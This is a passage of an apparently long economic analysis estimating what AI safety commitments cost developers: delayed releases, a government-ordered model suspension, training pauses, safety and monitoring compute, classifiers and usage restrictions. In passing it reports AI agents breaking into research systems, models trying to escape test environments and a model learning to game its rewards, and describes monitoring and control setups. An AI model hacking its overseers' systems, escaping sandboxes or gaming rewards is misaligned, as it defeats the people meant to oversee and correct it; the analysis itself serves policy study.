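| 8 months | $0.96bn | $0.62bn | $0.78bn |

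With calendar decay, the half-life hardly affects the loss from a short delay, which is always close to one month of launch revenue, so an estimator should spend most of the effort on r₀. With release decay and a successor released on schedule, the loss is four times as large at an eight-month half-life as at a two-month one.

The loss is largest when calendar decay is combined with a permanently late schedule. Each model then misses its first month, worth $0.92bn, but earns $0.32bn in an extra month at the end while customers wait for its successor. The developer loses about $0.6bn on every model until it makes up the lost month, or about $2.4bn over two years. Any customers who leave for good would add to that loss.

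Market growth affects all of these figures, because the half-life in the formulas has to be that of a model's revenue, which can hold up in a growing market even as the model quickly loses market share. Anthropic's total revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026. If a model's share of a total growing that fast halved every four months, its revenue would take about 15 months to halve. The one-month losses would then be $0.98bn with calendar decay and $0.78bn with release decay, much closer together than before. Growth that fast can't last for many years, but ignoring it would understate the cost of delays at a company like Anthropic.

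### From lost revenue to lost profit

Lost profit is lost revenue minus the inference cost saved. At the 30% gross margin from the GPT-5 study, the $0.92bn of lost revenue becomes $0.28bn of lost profit, and the $0.39bn becomes $0.12bn.

These are probably underestimates for a model that mainly serves paying customers, because OpenAI's inference costs include serving free users, which made up almost half of the total in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues cite reporting that OpenAI spent about $4.5bn on serving paying users that year, which implies a gross margin of about 65% on those users. At that margin, the two losses are $0.60bn and $0.25bn.

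All four figures assume that the chips freed by the delay are used for other work worth their rental cost, so the loss is larger if the chips sit idle and smaller if customers are waiting for compute.

### The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5

The US government created something close to a natural experiment on June 12, 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, citing national security. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell foreign users from American ones in real time (Stan 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), so it disabled both models for everyone. They stayed offline until July 1.

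The government-ordered suspension of two Anthropic models affected sales in much the same way as a 19-day release delay, though it wasn't a safety commitment. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that customers kept access to all its other models, so the direct loss was the incremental revenue from the two suspended models.

The formulas give a rough prediction of $50m to $370m in lost revenue for Fable 5's 19 days offline. July's data suggests incremental revenue of $220m to $620m a month, where the upper figure assumes that none of Fable 5's customers would have bought another Anthropic model. With a four-month half-life and a successor after six months, the loss would be $130m to $370m with calendar decay and $50m to $140m with release decay.

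The best evidence of what happened is Hammond's one-sentence report that Anthropic's revenue growth "took a hit" in June, largely because of the government's decision, and has since rebounded. Hammond gives no figure. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47bn in May to $65bn in July, and steady growth over that period would have added about $0.7bn to monthly revenue in June. A loss of $370m would have wiped out about half of that growth, while a loss of $50m would hardly have been noticeable. Hammond's wording therefore fits the upper part of the range better, but a single phrase is weak evidence.

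Anthropic's prospectus mentions reputational harm from the June restrictions but gives no estimate of lost sales. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) shows that the prospectus's warning of "material revenue losses" refers to actions in February, when the government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

The loss is also hard to detect in quarterly totals, because even $370m is only about 3% of second-quarter revenue, which was $11.56bn, up from $4.73bn in the first quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Before the suspension, Anthropic had expected $10.9bn, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. It beat that forecast by more than $600m despite losing its best model for most of June, so its forecasting error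 was larger than the whole effect that the formulas predict.

Comparing the second quarter with the third doesn't isolate the effect either. Nearly all of the suspension fell in the second quarter, along with most of the spring's rapid growth. In the third quarter, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, Anthropic launched Opus 5, and price cuts and discounts slowed Anthropic's growth.

The two annualised figures probably don't reflect the suspension at all. According to a definition quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscription revenue. If Anthropic measured July's usage at the end of the month, the 28 days began on July 4, after the models had returned. May's figure predates Fable 5's launch. Daily revenue by model for June would probably settle the question, but Anthropic hasn't published it.

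Even with that data, the suspension would be an imperfect guide to voluntary delays. It took a model away from customers who had just started using it, which is more disruptive than releasing one late. But customers could blame the government for the suspension, whereas they would blame Anthropic for a delay it chose.

### Comparison with drug launches

Drug companies have been estimating the cost of delay for longer. In 2024, Smith, DiMasi and Getz, of the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, estimated that each day of delay costs a typical drug about $500,000 in lost sales. This is well below the several million dollars often quoted in the industry. Fable 5's incremental revenue in July works out at $7m to $20m a day. The comparison is a little unfair because the drug figure is an average that includes many minor products, and Fable 5 was a flagship.

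A day's delay also removes a different part of a drug's sales than of a model's. A successful drug's sales usually climb for years and then collapse when its patent expires, and a late launch generally doesn't move the expiry date. The drug therefore loses a day of sales near their peak, while a model with release decay and a successor that arrives on schedule loses a day when its sales are lowest. However, the drug company's lost day is often a decade away, and at a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar lost in ten years costs only 39 cents today. An AI developer loses the money within months, so discounting barely reduces the cost.

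## The cost of pausing a training run

A developer that pauses a training run keeps paying for the hardware it reserved. The amount it pays for hardware that the pause leaves unused is the idle-capital cost. The developer may also have to repeat some training when it restarts, and its engineers have to fix whatever caused the pause. As a formula:

cost of a pause = (H × c × d × s) + R + E

H is the amount of hardware reserved, c is the daily cost per unit, d is the number of days, and s is the share of the hardware that the developer can't put to other use. The part in brackets is the idle-capital cost. R is the cost of restarting, and E is the cost of the engineering work.

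The developer owes the payments whether or not it pauses, so they are only a proxy for the opportunity cost of the pause. That cost is the value of the training the chips would have done, which is much harder to observe. The developer presumably expected the training to be worth at least the price of the chips, so when hardware actually sits idle, the formula is more likely to understate the loss than overstate it.

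### Why idle chips cost almost as much as busy ones

The owner of a data centre pays most of its cost before the centre does any work. Accountants spread a machine's price over its useful life and call each year's share depreciation. A $50,000 chip with a five-year life depreciates by $10,000 a year. AI chips lose value largely because newer ones do the same work more cheaply, which happens whether or not the old ones are running. A chip that sits idle for two weeks therefore still uses up two weeks of its useful life.

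A developer that rents its chips is in a similar position if it has a long contract with fixed payments, as Anthropic does.

Switching chips off saves electricity but little money. Epoch AI models a typical US data centre whose computing equipment can draw one gigawatt. It assumes that the equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14%, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity then costs about $590m a year, or $23m for two weeks, which is 7% of the data centre's cost over those two weeks.

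### A two-week pause at a one-gigawatt data centre

Such a data centre costs $38bn up front and $0.9bn a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Writing off the $38bn evenly over five years gives $7.6bn a year. Running costs bring the total to $8.5bn a year, or about $23m a day. Two fully idle weeks therefore cost about $326m.

A five-year write-off leaves out interest and assumes the building wears out as fast as the chips. Epoch AI's own model corrects both errors. It calculates the yearly cost as 0.24 times the price of servers and networking plus 0.13 times the price of the facilities, instead of 0.20 times the price of everything. The two corrections cancel out, so Epoch AI also arrives at $8.5bn a year.

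The result is more sensitive to how long the chips last. The table shows the cost for different chip lifetimes and includes interest, which the simple method leaves out. The last column shows the cost if the developer finds equally valuable work for 80% of the hardware.

| Assumptions | Cost per year | Two weeks, all idle | Two weeks, 80% reused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything written off over 5 years, no interest | $8.5bn | $326m | $65m |
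| Everything written off over 5 years, 10% interest | $10.9bn | $419m | $84m |
| Epoch AI's model, 3-year life for computing equipment | $13bn | $499m | $100m |
| Epoch AI's model, 7-year life for computing equipment | $7bn | $268m | $54m |

The purchase price is uncertain too. In a separate estimate, Epoch AI puts it at $44bn per gigawatt, including $30bn for computing hardware. With the same multipliers and running costs, two idle weeks would cost about $380m.

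Asset lives and interest change the estimate by a factor of about two, while reusing 80% of the hardware cuts it by a factor of five. An estimator should therefore spend more time finding out how the chips were used during the pause than on the accounting. The last column of the table assumes that the replacement work is worth as much as the paused training, which is optimistic because a developer normally gives its chips to the most valuable work first. If the replacement work is worth half as much, the developer loses all the value of the idle 20% and half the value of the other 80%. The cost is then 60% of $326m, or $196m, three times the figure in the table.

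### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some reinforcement learning (RL) training in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into real computer systems during tests. RL is a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for doing well.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reports that the company paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and separately kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it did smaller training runs and tests to check its safeguards. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

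OpenAI writes that meeting its new security standards has caused "great cost and delays" to its research. That phrase covers the whole effort to secure its research systems, which included a lot of engineering, so it doesn't describe what the two-week pause cost. The company gives no amount.

Forlini reports that experts told *Fortune* in early August that OpenAI had probably spent between $4m and $15m on computing power to investigate one of the incidents. This estimate covers only the investigation and excludes the cost of any hardware that stood idle. Even $15m would pay for only about 15 hours of the one-gigawatt data centre.

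It is unclear whether the run held in August has started. OpenAI halted RL on its most capable models again in September, after another security incident. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story, dates the resumption to October 1, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the suspension lasted 11 days. Neither report identifies the held run as part of the resumed training.

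If that run started on October 1, OpenAI had held it for at least 44 days. Leaving a gigawatt of computing capacity fully idle for that long would cost about $1.0bn. But the run was only planned, and OpenAI may never have set chips aside for it. In that case, the hold delayed the run's results but left no hardware idle.

OpenAI's restrictions on its Astra model seem to have been short-lived, at least for the product. On August 7, the company found preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack abilities, and it tightened security for all work on the model. By September 8, its finance chief was presenting GPT-6 Astra to customers as the world's most intelligent model (Friar 2026, *The Work Now Within Reach*).

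### Where the freed chips went

The best public evidence on redeployment is in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which follows the company's RL computing power through two sets of restrictions.

On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service that its training relied on to give each model a closed-off computer to work in. It then restored the service with much tighter rules. The computing power used for reinforcement learning (RL) fell sharply while teams adapted their work, and most Astra-class RL experiments over the next two and a half weeks tested the new safety and security measures.

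The restrictions of August 7 applied specifically to Astra. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips in these workloads and that the total fell by about 2%.

So s, the share of chips left idle, was about 15% for the chips that Astra gave up in August. It was probably much higher in July, though OpenAI gives no figure, because that shutdown affected a service that many projects shared and researchers had few places to move their work. In August they could run similar experiments on other models. With 15% of the chips idle, a two-week pause at the one-gigawatt data centre would cost $49m, compared with $326m if all of them were idle.

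The 85% is a share of chips and doesn't measure the value of the work they were used for. Researchers presumably preferred Astra and used weaker models only because they had to. The Deep View cites an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the slowdown had moved a significant amount of computing power and many researchers to alignment and monitoring. Chips used for this safety work aren't idle, but the developer still gives up the capability research they would have been used for.

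If customers are waiting for capacity, as Anthropic's probably were in the third quarter, a developer can also use the freed chips to serve them. It could then rent fewer new chips, although a two-week pause may end before any existing rental contract does. The hardware can also limit such moves because, as Friar notes, training a frontier model and running a fast, interactive agent make different demands on it.

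### Anthropic's pause and its earlier interruptions

Anthropic's pause was longer than OpenAI's but also partial. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 31, 2026) explains that the company paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks on models it had not yet released. An RL environment is a set of tasks and the software that scores them. During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier that detects and blocks a model's attempts to get out of its test environment. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better version of the classifier.

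Anthropic may have been able to keep most of its chips busy, because lower-risk environments could continue running. It hasn't published anything like OpenAI's data on chip use, so this is a guess.

Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but the move does not belong in the cost of the summer pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that it began in April, three months before Anthropic disclosed the incidents. Most of the teams had finished the work by early summer.

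The transfer still illustrates how hard E is to estimate. If each engineer costs $1m a year in pay and benefits, 150 of them cost about $38m over three months. The opportunity cost may be higher, because Anthropic's product teams stopped developing most new features in the meantime. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's revenue at roughly $14m a year per employee, or $525m for 150 people over three months. That surely overstates the loss, since most of the revenue came from existing products that kept selling.

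An earlier episode gives an idea of R, the cost of restarting. In February Anthropic discarded three days of RL on its Mythos Preview model after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. It resumed training from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the problem began. Redeployment can't reduce this loss, because the chips have already done the work. Anthropic hasn't published the size of the run, but three days would cost $70m if it used the whole one-gigawatt data centre, or $7m if it used a tenth.

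A developer that plans a pause can save a checkpoint first and lose almost no training progress when it restarts. If it has to halt suddenly, it loses the progress made since the last checkpoint, and more if it has to go back further to find a version it trusts.

Anthropic's other interruption this spring may have left no chips idle. In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the underlying software, and it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. Training can continue during such a freeze, so the main costs were engineers' time and slower improvement of the models.

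### One run or the whole company

OpenAI stressed in its policy newsletter that its measures were "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products." A company-wide halt to training would cost far more than pausing one run, and the cost would rise faster than the amount of hardware involved.

A developer that paused one run on 0.2 gigawatts of hardware for two weeks, and found equally valuable work for 85% of that hardware, would incur an idle-capital cost of about $10m. If it instead halted all training and research, it might have two gigawatts to reassign. Only customers could use that capacity, because there would be no other research projects to move the chips to. If customers could use a quarter of it, the cost would be about $490m. The halt would involve ten times as much hardware but cost fifty times as much, because the idle share would rise from 15% to 75%.

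Anthropic's spending gives a rough upper limit on how much compute spending a pause could waste at a real company. It spent nearly $10bn on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, or about $1.5bn every two weeks. A pause would waste all of that only if Anthropic also stopped serving customers. Pausing only training and research would waste less, but the company doesn't publish the hardware split that would show how much less.

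If a pause delays a release, the developer also loses revenue. An estimator can add that loss to the idle-capital cost if the developer later buys extra computing power to keep its other projects on schedule. If those projects are instead delayed by the length of the pause, the revenue lost on all of them already includes the value of the idle chips, so adding the idle-capital cost would count it twice.

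### What the companies have not disclosed

Neither company has published enough to fill in the formula.

| Part of the formula | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware reserved | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Days | Two weeks for models meant for deployment; largest run held from August 18 or earlier, end unknown | "Several weeks"; longer for some environments |
| Share left idle | About 15% of the chips Astra gave up in one week of August; no figure for July | Not disclosed |
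| Restart and engineering | "Substantial engineering work" | No figure for the pause |

The missing hardware figure matters most because the idle-capital cost is proportional to it. Each 0.1 gigawatts left fully idle for two weeks costs about $33m, so a pause that idled a full gigawatt would cost about $310m more than one that idled 0.05 gigawatts.

Even knowing the full cost of a pause would not show how much of it came from keeping a commitment. OpenAI shut down its container service after discovering that its own AI agents had compromised its research systems, and almost any company would do that without having promised anything. The Astra restrictions are more likely to reflect a commitment, because Forlini reports that OpenAI's safety framework committed it to pausing development of a model that reached the Critical threshold, to allow time for further safeguards. OpenAI paused many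 Astra workloads but let others continue under stricter security, and it was already rewriting the framework by August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Only the part of the pause that OpenAI would have skipped if it had never published that threshold counts towards the cost of the commitment, and no one outside the company could estimate that part.

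## The cost of compute given to safety research, testing and monitoring

Safety research, testing and monitoring usually take chips that a developer was already using for other work, so their cost is mostly an opportunity cost. A pause, by contrast, leaves the developer with chips to reassign.

### The shadow price of compute

The shadow price of compute is the value a developer would get from the best alternative use of one more unit of computing power. Suppose a developer rents chips at $3 an hour and earns $7.50 an hour from each chip that serves customers. If customers are waiting and there are no more chips to rent, using a chip for an hour of safety research costs the developer $7.50. If it can rent a replacement at short notice for $4 an hour, that hour costs $4. If some of its chips are idle, the hour costs almost nothing.

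Developers can't close these gaps quickly because they order capacity years ahead. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) quotes a statement in Anthropic's prospectus that demand for compute has historically exceeded what the company had available. This shortage keeps the shadow price of compute above the contract price. If demand fell short of expectations, the same long contracts would push the shadow price below the contract price. Kahn thinks Anthropic's compute commitments would then reduce its margins, but safety research would also become cheap because there would be little other use for the chips. Mowshowitz expects the shortage to continue and Anthropic to need more compute than it has contracted for.

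### Three prices for the same 5%

Suppose a developer has a compute bill of $10bn a quarter, about the same as Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026, and gives an extra 5% of its compute to safety research for six months. At contract prices, that compute costs $1bn.

If the 5% comes from compute that would have served customers, the developer loses $2.5bn of revenue, because at a gross margin of 60% each dollar spent on inference brings in $2.50. The loss consists of the $1bn contract price of the compute and $1.5bn of margin. The developer could lose less by turning away its lowest-paying customers first. If those customers pay half the average rate, the loss is $1.25bn.

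If the 5% comes from capability research, the next model arrives later. Suppose research's share of all compute falls from 50% to 45%. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, progress slows by about 5%. Six months at that pace delays the next model by about nine days. For the example model that adds $1bn a month at launch, the formulas for delayed releases give a loss of $0.1bn to $0.3bn. The loss reaches about $0.8bn over two years if every later model is also nine days late and loses value from its original launch date.

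| Source of the 5% | What the developer gives up | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers who pay the average | Revenue | $2.5bn |
| Customers who pay half the average | Revenue | $1.25bn |
| Capability research | Revenue from later models | $0.1bn to $0.8bn |
| Spare capacity | Electricity, if the developer pays for it separately | Up to $0.07bn |

An accountant would record the same $1bn in every row.

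The research figure is probably too low. A developer that accepted this figure would move chips from research to serving customers until an extra chip was worth the same in either use. Anthropic describes itself as "first and foremost a research lab", and Gan infers from the filing that it sells less inference than customers would buy so that it can keep compute for research. If that is right, Anthropic values its research compute at more than the revenue it turns away. The formulas count only sales delayed by a few days, but Anthropic may also value its lead over rivals and the chance that an experiment leads to something much better. The revenue from the next customers in line is therefore a reasonable minimum for the value of research compute at a developer that is turning customers away.

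The customer figure may also be too low. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. If that share held in the second quarter, about $1.5bn of compute supported $11.6bn of revenue, or more than $7 of revenue per dollar of compute. However, a developer would normally cut back free users before paying ones, and it can recover some lost revenue by raising prices when it has less to sell.

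### Gan's model of who should pay

Gan models whether a regulator that wants more compute to go to safety should take it from customers or from capability research. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period", from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It has a single developer, whose compute doubles every six months. In the reference case, 50% of the compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

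Compute has diminishing returns whether it goes to research, safety or customers. Halving the research share slows research by about 30% at first and delays the end of the period by 4.1 months. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces the monthly risk of losing control of AI. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds it up by only about a fifth. The value customers receive rises with the quality of the model multiplied by the square root of their compute.

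Gan measures the customer services lost when compute is taken from each source. Taking compute from customers reduces their services immediately. Taking it from research delays better models and the end of the takeoff period, when capability research stops and its chips become available for other work. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the world to the risks of each level for longer. In the baseline, a unit of compute taken from research reduces risk by 25% more than a unit taken from customers.

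Research is the cheaper source when it removes more risk for each unit of services lost:

R(research)/c(research) > R(customers)/c(customers)

R is the reduction in risk and c is the loss of services. The risk here is cumulative hazard, the monthly risks added up over the takeoff period. The comparison depends heavily on how much customers gain when the takeoff period ends. Gan calls this gain the finishing premium. If customers have a share i of compute just before the end and i_c just after it, the premium is

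√(i_c/i) − 1

Taking compute from research is cheaper if the premium is below 34%. With i at 35.2%, the premium is below 34% only if customers receive less than 63.5% of compute after the period ends.

| Source of extra safety compute | Services lost per unit of compute share | Risk removed per unit of services lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | 39.3 | 0.084 |
| Research, if customers can use all the freed chips (i_c = 95%) | 66.1 | 0.062 |
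| Research, if they can use none of them (i_c = 45%) | 37.1 | 0.111 |

Gan's main case assumes that customers can use all the freed chips. The premium is then 64%, so the extra compute for safety should come from customers' share. The regulator in this case allows customers to lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. With constant shares, research keeps its 50% of compute, safety rises to 14.8% and customers fall to 35.2%.

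The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%, or to 51% if the developer does more of the safety work early. The 75% is a starting assumption that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes how risk responds to capability and research. Starting from 25% instead gives a final risk of 14% with early safety work and doesn't change which source is cheaper.

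Other assumptions do change the answer. If research starts with more than 64% of compute, taking safety compute from research costs less than taking it from customers, even if customers can use all the freed chips. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending went to something other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%. Taking compute from research also costs less if the regulator allows customers to lose more than about 30% of their services, because each further cut hurts them more.

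Gan's cost differs from the commitment cost C because it measures services with an index that has no prices, and it counts a free user's loss even though the developer loses no sale. The model also has no strategic rival, only a 12-month limit on delays. It is more useful for identifying which facts matter, such as the research share and how easily chips can be switched to serving customers, than for producing a dollar figure.

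*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers much stricter safety rules. A regulator caps the monthly risk of catastrophe and also limits delay to a year. In one policy that satisfies both limits, the developer first puts all its compute into safety research and then repeats its original development schedule. Compute quadruples in a year, so repeating the schedule a year late takes only an eighth of the developer's compute, compared with half originally.

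If safety research is barely productive enough for this policy to work, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services, including everything they would have received in the first two years. At Gan's baseline productivity, the smallest loss is 4.1%, when the policy starts with 7.5 months of safety research. The 11.5% loss in the other paper covers only the takeoff period and equals about 0.37% of the value of five years of services. If both papers measure those services the same way, customers lose 11 to 36 times as much under the stricter rules.

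### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI's four-year pledge of July 2023 covered "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Chips acquired later don't count, so the pledge becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grows. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data-centre capacity has grown about 3× a year since 2023, reaching 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. That implies roughly 0.2 gigawatts in 2023. A fifth of that is about 2% of the 2025 total, and would be about 0.35% of the 12 gigawatts that OpenAI might have by the end of 2027.

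The table shows the cost of the pledge under three readings. The cost of the 2023 compute is based on a typical one-gigawatt data centre, which costs $8.5bn a year. The last figure is based on testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50bn on compute in 2026.

| Reading of the pledge | Cost per year at contract prices |
| --- | --- |
| 20% of 2023 compute in total, spread evenly over four years | $90m |
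| 20% of 2023 compute in each of four years | $360m |
| 20% of all compute in 2026 | $10bn |

The wording rules out the $10bn reading, although people often describe the pledge as "20% of its compute". It is consistent with either $90m or $360m, and it doesn't specify whether "secured" includes chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Including them would raise both figures.

OpenAI apparently failed to meet even the less costly interpretations of its commitment. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team never came close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. It also reported that no one told the team how to calculate the 20%, or whether most of it might arrive in the fourth year. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, less than a year into the four-year period.

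Those refusals suggest that the shadow price was high, since a company with idle chips would have had little reason to refuse. A fifth of OpenAI's compute, at a few hundred million dollars a year, was also a large expense for the company in 2023. The pledge would be far easier to keep today, so a developer that can choose when to deliver has a reason to wait.

### What Anthropic gives to safety research

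Anthropic hasn't pledged a share of its compute to safety, but its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how it allocates compute. Safety took about 6% of research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

If research and development used between half and 73% of all compute, safety's share of the total was 3% to 4.4%. At the third quarter's spending rate, that is roughly $300m to $440m a quarter at contract prices. One week may not be typical, and Gan notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labels. C includes only the part that Anthropic would cut if it had made no safety promises.

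The 6% may also understate the effort put into safety. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training. A safety team can spend most of its budget on people, and giving it twice as many chips wouldn't double its output. A company can therefore spend a lot on a compute pledge and achieve little if the team lacks the researchers to use it.

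### Testing before release

The compute needed to test a model usually costs far less than a delay to its release. A thousand chips running for a week at $3 an hour each cost about $0.5m. If the developer takes them from customers who would have paid $7.50 an hour, the cost is about $1.3m. But if the tests delay the release by that week, the developer of a model that adds $1bn a month at launch loses about $80m to $230m of revenue, at least 60 times as much. If the tests could run in parallel, using ten times as many chips to finish in two days would be well worth the money.

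Some tests delay a model's release because testers need to see one result before they choose the next attack, or because outside experts need time with the finished model. A developer can avoid most of this delay by testing early versions during training, though the final model may behave differently.

Public information on testing costs is poor. OpenAI reported that it scaled up its robustness testing for Astra but did not say how much that cost. An estimator needs the number of test runs, the compute for each run, the staff time and the days added to the schedule. The added days usually matter most, but there are none if the tests finish while the developer is still preparing the launch for other reasons.

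### Monitoring and the 20% figure

OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August 2026, around the time of its two-week training pause. It estimates the monitoring overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" but says this varies a lot between workloads. The system covers RL training and evaluations in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. For Astra, it covers all inference with tools.

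The cost as a share of all compute is therefore

monitoring overhead × monitored share of all compute

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI didn't say what share of its compute is monitored. If the share is 10%, monitoring adds 2% to the company's compute needs, or about $1bn a year on a $50bn annual compute bill. If it is 30%, monitoring adds 6%, or $3bn.

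eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* first reports the 20% correctly, but then wrongly describes it as a developer dedicating a fifth of a computing cluster to policing AI. Even if OpenAI monitored everything a cluster did, the monitoring would take a sixth of the chips, because 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of work make 120 in total. The share is lower still in RL, because the 20% applies to inference, which includes the model's attempts at tasks but not the updates to its weights.

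OpenAI told The Register that it won't pass the cost of the monitoring on to customers, because it monitors internal research. OpenAI therefore bears the cost by doing less research or spending more on compute.

Human review probably adds little to the cost of monitoring. IT之家 reports that one of Anthropic's systems checks its AI agents' actions before they happen. In August, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, but only about 50 of them reach a person. If each took half a day to investigate, five full-time employees could do the work. OpenAI's system needs people on call as well, because staff have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm on the most serious alerts before they are expected to pause the activity.

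### How classifier overhead fell

Monitoring can need much less compute as developers improve it. Anthropic's safety classifiers are separate models that check customers' conversations for dangerous material, such as instructions for making biological weapons. An early prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts to get around it, but it used a lot of compute and refused too many harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2025, describes an improved version that increased inference compute by 23.7%. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* described a version that increased it by about 1%.

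Most of the saving came from checking in stages. A classifier that needs very little compute screens every conversation by reading the model's internal activity, and only suspicious conversations go to a second classifier that needs more. Since nearly all customers ask harmless questions, the second classifier rarely runs.

If paying customers accounted for 27% of Anthropic's $10bn compute bill in the third quarter, applying the older classifiers to all of their traffic would have cost about $640m, and applying the newer ones about $27m. So an estimate of C based on the 2025 paper would be more than 20 times too high. The newer classifiers also refuse fewer harmless requests, so they annoy fewer customers.

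OpenAI's 20% overhead may not fall as far, because its system already checks every token with classifiers that use little compute and passes only suspicious activity to automated investigators that use more. The overhead may be high because those investigators examine long sequences of actions by AI agents, some of which are attempting cyberattacks as part of their training. These actions would look suspicious far more often than ordinary customer traffic.

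Monitoring could also become more expensive if models' written reasoning stops being a reliable guide to what they are doing. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, warn that this reliability may be fragile. They find that a developer can sometimes get the same performance from a smaller model that reasons for longer and is easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more inference compute, and they call this extra compute a "monitorability tax". An estimator should add it to the monitoring overhead if the developer chose the smaller model for safety reasons.

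### Safety work that improves products

Some safety research earns back part of its cost. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer, grew partly out of alignment research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. OpenAI's current alignment work includes training models to be more honest about their limitations and stopping them from earning rewards without doing the task properly, and customers who pay for working code want both improvements.

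Suppose a developer spends $1bn on compute for safety research, and some of the results replace product work that would have cost $300m. The gross cost is $1bn and the net cost is $700m. Similarly, in Gan's model, when safety research also advances capability, the same allocation delays progress less and customers lose fewer services.

Because of this overlap, a developer could also meet a pledge to devote a certain share of compute to safety by relabeling reliability work as safety research, without reallocating any compute. C would be close to zero, but the pledge would add almost no safety. Checking for this would be difficult at Anthropic, which told investors that it assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". An auditor would have to decide which experiments count as safety research and then find out which of them the company had already planned.

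## Revenue lost through usage restrictions and safeguards

A developer can release a model on time and still lose sales to its safety commitments. It may refuse some customers, forbid some uses, block some requests or set conditions that some buyers won't accept. Estimating the loss takes four numbers:

net cost = (X × q × m) − G

X is the exposed revenue, which is what the affected customers would spend on the affected products without the restriction. q is the share of that revenue the developer loses because customers leave or spend less, and m is the profit margin on the lost revenue. G is the profit on any business the developer wins because of the restriction.

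Suppose a restriction affects customers who would otherwise spend $1bn a year. If they cut their spending by a quarter and the margin is 60%, the developer loses $150m of profit. If the restriction also attracts $100m of new business at the same margin, the developer gains $60m, and the net cost is $90m.

The direct loss can't exceed exposed revenue, because customers can't withhold more than they would have spent. Exposed revenue has to be based on future spending, though, because at a company whose revenue grew 47% in a quarter, last year's sales to a group of customers are a poor guide to what that group would buy next year. Customers who react to a restriction that doesn't directly affect them need separate values of X and q.

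The profit a developer loses with each dollar of revenue depends on how scarce compute is. The examples below assume a 60% margin, so each lost dollar of revenue reduces profit by 60 cents. If another customer would pay 90 cents for the freed compute, the developer loses only 10 cents. Anthropic probably had customers waiting in the third quarter of 2026, so the examples may overstate its losses.

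### The customers Anthropic flagged

Anthropic's share-sale filing contains the best public figure for revenue at risk from usage restrictions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that customers Anthropic identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms produced 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Total revenue for the period was $33.242bn, so these customers paid between $1.7bn and $2.3bn.

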